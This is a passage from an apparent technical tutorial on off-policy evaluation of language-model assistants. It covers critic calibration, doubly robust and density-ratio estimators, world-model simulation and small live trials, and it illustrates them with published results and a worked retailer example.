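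Pei and colleagues averaged three critics with different seeds, then resampled the test patients 500 times without refitting the critics. Their interval for the clinicians' fitted Q score is about ±0.014. Even a simple average of the 4,043 training outcomes would have an interval of about ±0.022, so their interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. They acknowledge that it excludes variation from retraining.

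The retailer can refit a linear critic on frozen embeddings several hundred times, but might manage only five or ten refits of a fully trained language model. That is enough to notice a spread of several percentage points in the scores. But if every refit overvalues the same unlogged reply, the scores will be close together and all too high.

### Compare predictions with outcomes

The checks so far concern the overall score. A *calibration* check compares the critic's predictions with outcomes across many states. The retailer can fit a critic for the old assistant, apply it to held-out conversations, and group the turns by predicted value. If the critic predicts about 0.80 for 500 turns, about 400 of them should come from successful conversations. This check can reveal a critic whose predictions are right on average but too high for angry customers and too low for calm ones.

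Checking a critic requires measuring both correlation and calibration. Predictions of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 for states with true values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 have a correlation of 1 with those values but are badly calibrated. A critic that predicts the average outcome, say 0.62, for every customer is calibrated but can't distinguish between customers.

In simulated tasks, researchers can observe more than one outcome from the same state. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a value head to a language-model agent that does household tasks, shops online and runs simulated science experiments. They restore two intermediate states, let the agent continue four times from each, and train the value head to predict each state's average return. An evaluator can use the same procedure to test a value head on states kept out of training.

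The continuations come from a frozen copy of the agent that produced the original trajectories, so agreement with their returns would show that the value head is accurate for that agent. Evaluating a new agent would require continuations from the new agent. The retailer can't run this test from logs, because it can't return a customer to turn three and try again. Better training results are not a substitute for the test, because in the method of Ma and colleagues, the credits assigned to an agent's actions add up to the correct total even if the value head's intermediate predictions are wrong.

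### Error, rank and regret

When the true values are known, evaluators use three main measures. *Absolute error* is the distance between a policy's estimated and true values. *Rank correlation* compares the order of several policies' estimates with the order of their true values, and is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed. *Regret* is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy with the highest estimate.

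Suppose three assistants truly solve 60%, 66% and 70% of problems. An evaluator that scores them 80%, 86% and 90% has an average error of 20 points, a rank correlation of 1 and zero regret. A second evaluator scores them 60%, 71% and 69%. Its average error is only 2 points, but its rank correlation is 0.5 and its regret is 4 points, because it ranks the second-best assistant first.

A team choosing among ten candidates cares most about regret. The retailer has one candidate and wants to compare it with a known rate of 62%, so it needs a low absolute error.

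DOPE, a 2021 benchmark of simulated control tasks, uses all three measures and includes fitted Q evaluation among its methods. Its results in other tests vary widely. Fitted Q evaluation ranked policies well in Tang and Wiens's sepsis simulation, but its success in the economic simulation described earlier depended on who had produced the logs. The most recent result, an average correlation of 0.10, comes from the language-agent experiments, but the version tested there did not follow the agents' own actions, as discussed below.

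### Correcting the critic with logged outcomes

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the critic's score and uses logged outcomes to correct it. At each logged turn, it takes the *residual*, which is the Bellman target minus the critic's value for the logged reply. It then multiplies the residual by the importance weight up to that turn:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_1^i)+\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^i\left(r_t^i+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}^i)-\hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\right)\right],\qquad w_t^i=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}{\pi_b(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}$$

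Here $\hat V(s)$ is the critic's average value over the target policy's replies, and it is zero after the last turn. The estimate is correct on average if either the critic or the behaviour probabilities are exact, as long as the logs cover the target policy's replies.

In the ten-session example, if a critic assigns reply C at $s_1$ a value of 0.95 instead of 0.75 and the error carries back to opening A, the fitted Q estimate rises from 0.625 to 0.725. Four sessions contain A and then C, and three of them are successful, so their residuals add up to $3-4\times0.95=-0.8$. Multiplying this by each session's weight of 1.25 and dividing by ten sessions gives a correction of −0.10, so the doubly robust estimate is still 0.625.

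The correction fails for reply E, which no session contains. If the critic values E at 0.90, the fitted Q estimate for the policy that sometimes gives E is also 0.725. Every weighted residual is zero, so the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.725 whatever E's true value is.

The critic should also be trained on different conversations from those used to compute the residuals. If it has memorised its training outcomes, its residuals on those conversations will be close to zero and would provide almost no correction.

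Long conversations cause a further problem because the weights grow exponentially with length, as in importance sampling. In the language-agent experiments, doubly robust estimates reached about $6\times10^{20}$ in magnitude on a task where no score can exceed 1. For free text, the retailer might apply the correction only to short conversations or to broad dialogue acts.

### A language-model policy scored in two ways

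Pei and colleagues designed their policy so that both methods could evaluate it. A language model assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. The system draws eight candidates from this distribution, prefers those on which the critic's two value heads roughly agree, and picks the one with the highest value. Because there are only 25 actions, the researchers can calculate the exact probability of each final choice. They divide the importance weights by their sum, which stabilises the estimate but adds some bias.

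| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with critic | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Policy based on SARSA values | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

Both methods rate the language model with the critic above the clinicians. Pei and colleagues treat such agreement as more informative than either result alone because the two methods fail in different ways. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doubly robust estimate starts from the same critics' predictions and one patient has about two-thirds of the total weight at the end of the stays. The clinicians' effective sample size is 500 automatically, since comparing a policy with itself gives every patient equal weight.

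At a second hospital, the researchers limited the weights by blending each policy with a model of the local clinicians. The doubly robust estimate of the improvement was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The weights were much more stable, but the estimate was for the blend rather than the original policy.

### Values for one turn at a time

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* compares four rules for when the coach should use a tool, such as a web search. It values each turn separately and applies a doubly robust correction to 280 rated turns from seven users. To estimate satisfaction, it also gives more weight to rated turns that resemble unrated ones.

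The policy that always uses a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for the policy that never uses one. But it had the lowest unweighted score for tool results and engagement, and its satisfaction score was slightly below that of the policy that never uses a tool. The combined score weights these two components differently according to users' health literacy, so the ranking of policies depends on those weights. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool had a negative estimated effect on both components.

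The researchers computed their intervals by resampling whole sessions, which is better than resampling turns. But the 23 sessions came from only seven users, so some users must have contributed several sessions, which may not be independent. A per-turn estimate treats the logged situations as fixed, so it would miss the benefit of a question that lowers satisfaction now but makes the next five turns easier.

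### Learning a single weight for each conversation

Density-ratio methods train a network to predict the importance weight directly, instead of multiplying probabilities. ENIGMA, the method of Jiang and colleagues, learns the ratio $\zeta(s,a)$ between how often the target policy and the logs produce a state and reply. With a reward only at the end, its estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i\zeta(s_{T_i}^i,a_{T_i}^i)\,G^i}{\sum_i\zeta(s_{T_i}^i,a_{T_i}^i)}$$

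The correct ratios must be consistent from turn to turn, so that after weighting, each conversation state occurs as often as the target policy's earlier replies would lead to it. A second network learns to find violations of this rule while the first learns to remove them. Neither network needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. Conversations vary in length, so the researchers pad them with dummy turns and join the end of each to the start of another, which lets them use a method designed for endless processes.

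Any gain in stability over importance sampling has to come from generalisation, as with occupancy-weighted fitted Q evaluation. Here the RoBERTa network can generalise by assigning similar ratios to similar conversations.

To test ENIGMA, 20 people each talked five times to each of the 24 flight-booking agents. ENIGMA's estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the people's scores, compared with 0.73 for conversations with a simulated customer. Some of the agents were very poor and easy to identify. Among the agents with reasonable scores, the correlations were 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulated customer.

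On 29 general chat agents, ENIGMA's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with human ratings across ten measures. The correlation fell to 0.73 with a tenth of the data and to 0.65 when the researchers left out logs from agents similar to the one under evaluation. If the retailer's new assistant follows a different strategy from the assistants in its logs, its situation is closer to the last case.

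Jiang and colleagues also tried LSTDQ, which fits only a Q-function, on two of the booking agents. Its estimates stayed at zero, which they attribute to each conversation having only one reward, at the end. Fitted Q evaluation that starts at zero also gives an estimate of zero if it stops before the final reward has propagated back to the opening turn, so the result is weak evidence that Q-functions can't evaluate dialogue.

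Google researchers used another density-ratio method, DualDICE, to evaluate a voice assistant that talks about animals. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* reports estimates for nine versions of the assistant and ratings from people who held 200 conversations with each. The correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.57, which could arise by chance about one time in nine. DualDICE ranked the four versions with recurrent networks in the same order as the raters but was much less accurate for the five with transformers.

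Some of these versions then talked to real users. In the table, SAQL is a Q-learning method that maximizes over candidate sentences, while CAQL maximizes over all possible sentence embeddings. The end-to-end version trains the language encoder and the Q-function together.

| Version | DualDICE estimate | Raters' score | Change in live conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer (existing system) | 4.55 | 5.67 | – |
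| SAQL, recurrent network | 5.13 | 5.17 | +30% |
| SAQL, transformer | 4.76 | 5.71 | +23% |
| CAQL, transformer | 4.91 | 5.86 | +18% |
| CAQL, recurrent network | 5.49 | 6.04 | +14% |
| SAQL, end-to-end | – | 6.53 | −0.7% |

All four new versions with a DualDICE estimate scored above the existing system, and all four held longer conversations. However, the version with the highest estimate had the smallest increase in conversation length. The raters' scores were no better at predicting length, since the version that real users talked to longest got the lowest score. That version also received 32% more explicit positive feedback than the existing system and 18% less negative feedback. DualDICE was estimating a total of raters' judgements, so even a perfect estimate might not have predicted how long users would talk. This is a reason for the retailer to use customers' own reports as the reward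 instead of staff ratings.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A world model predicts how the user or environment responds, so an evaluator can use it to simulate whole conversations with the new policy. ADWM, the method in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, represents each observation as a short vector. After the agent acts, a diffusion model produces the next vector by starting from random noise and removing it in 50 steps. An adapter turns this vector into a form the agent can read, and the agent acts again. Other networks predict the reward and whether the task has ended. The estimate averages 32 simulated runs in most settings.

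ADWM had an average rank correlation of 0.82 across six settings, compared with 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation. This comparison is unfair to fitted Q evaluation because its Bellman target used the highest-valued available action instead of the agent's own action. The paper's stated reason is that a language model does not supply a probability for every action, but sampling the agent's actions would have been enough to compute the target.

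The rankings are also based on few policies. In five of the six settings, the only policies compared are the same agent at five levels of random action. In one household-task setting, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across random seeds, although averaging the estimates across seeds before computing the correlation gave 0.80.

The published averages for these five settings show how different the three measures can be:

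| Setting | Rank correlation | Average absolute error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Simulated science | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Household tasks, first agent | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Household tasks, second agent | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Online shopping | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.012 |

In the fourth row, the agent that acted entirely at random never succeeded, but ADWM scored it 0.778. The retailer could use such a method to choose between assistants, but not to estimate a success rate. Checking the training loss on held-out data would not have revealed the problem either, since the researchers found no consistent relationship between that loss and the accuracy of the estimates.

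The agent under evaluation steers the simulated responses, which may introduce error. The diffusion model favours observations that make the agent's later actions more probable, whereas a real customer's answer depends on what the assistant has already written, not on what it is likely to write next. The steering would have no effect with exact importance ratios, but the paper leaves out the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are unknown. Removing the steering nevertheless made the rankings worse in two of the three environments tested.

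A simulator and a fitted critic make different errors, so a large difference between their estimates is a useful warning. Agreement is less informative if both were trained on the same logs.

### Collecting fresh logs between updates

A small live trial supplies the missing responses. The ADWM paper suggests ranking the candidates offline, then using a limited number of live conversations to test the best ones or those hardest to tell apart. If the retailer sends 500 conversations to the new assistant and 26% of them contain a new strategy, as in the earlier example, it will observe about 130 outcomes for those strategies.

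The critic can still help once live results arrive. Suppose it predicts an average success rate of 74% from the opening messages in the 10,000 logs. In 400 live conversations, it predicts 76%, but the new assistant succeeds in 69%. The retailer can subtract the seven-point gap from 74% to get an estimate of 67%, which adjusts for the trial customers having slightly easier problems than usual. This is a doubly robust estimate in which every importance weight is 1, because the new assistant wrote the live replies. If the critic's predictions explain a quarter of the variation in outcomes, the standard error falls from 2.3 to about 2.0 percentage points. The critic must not have been trained on the live conversations.

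Teams that repeatedly improve an assistant can collect such a batch after every update. If each update is small, the latest logs cover most of what the next version will do.

During each trial, the retailer should assign customers to versions at random and record the version, the tool results, the text the customer saw and the probability of the reply. The sepsis and health-coaching researchers had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities afterwards. Recording these probabilities during the trial would remove one source of error from later doubly robust estimates. If the engineers train the next version on one batch, they need to evaluate it on another batch collected after that version is final.
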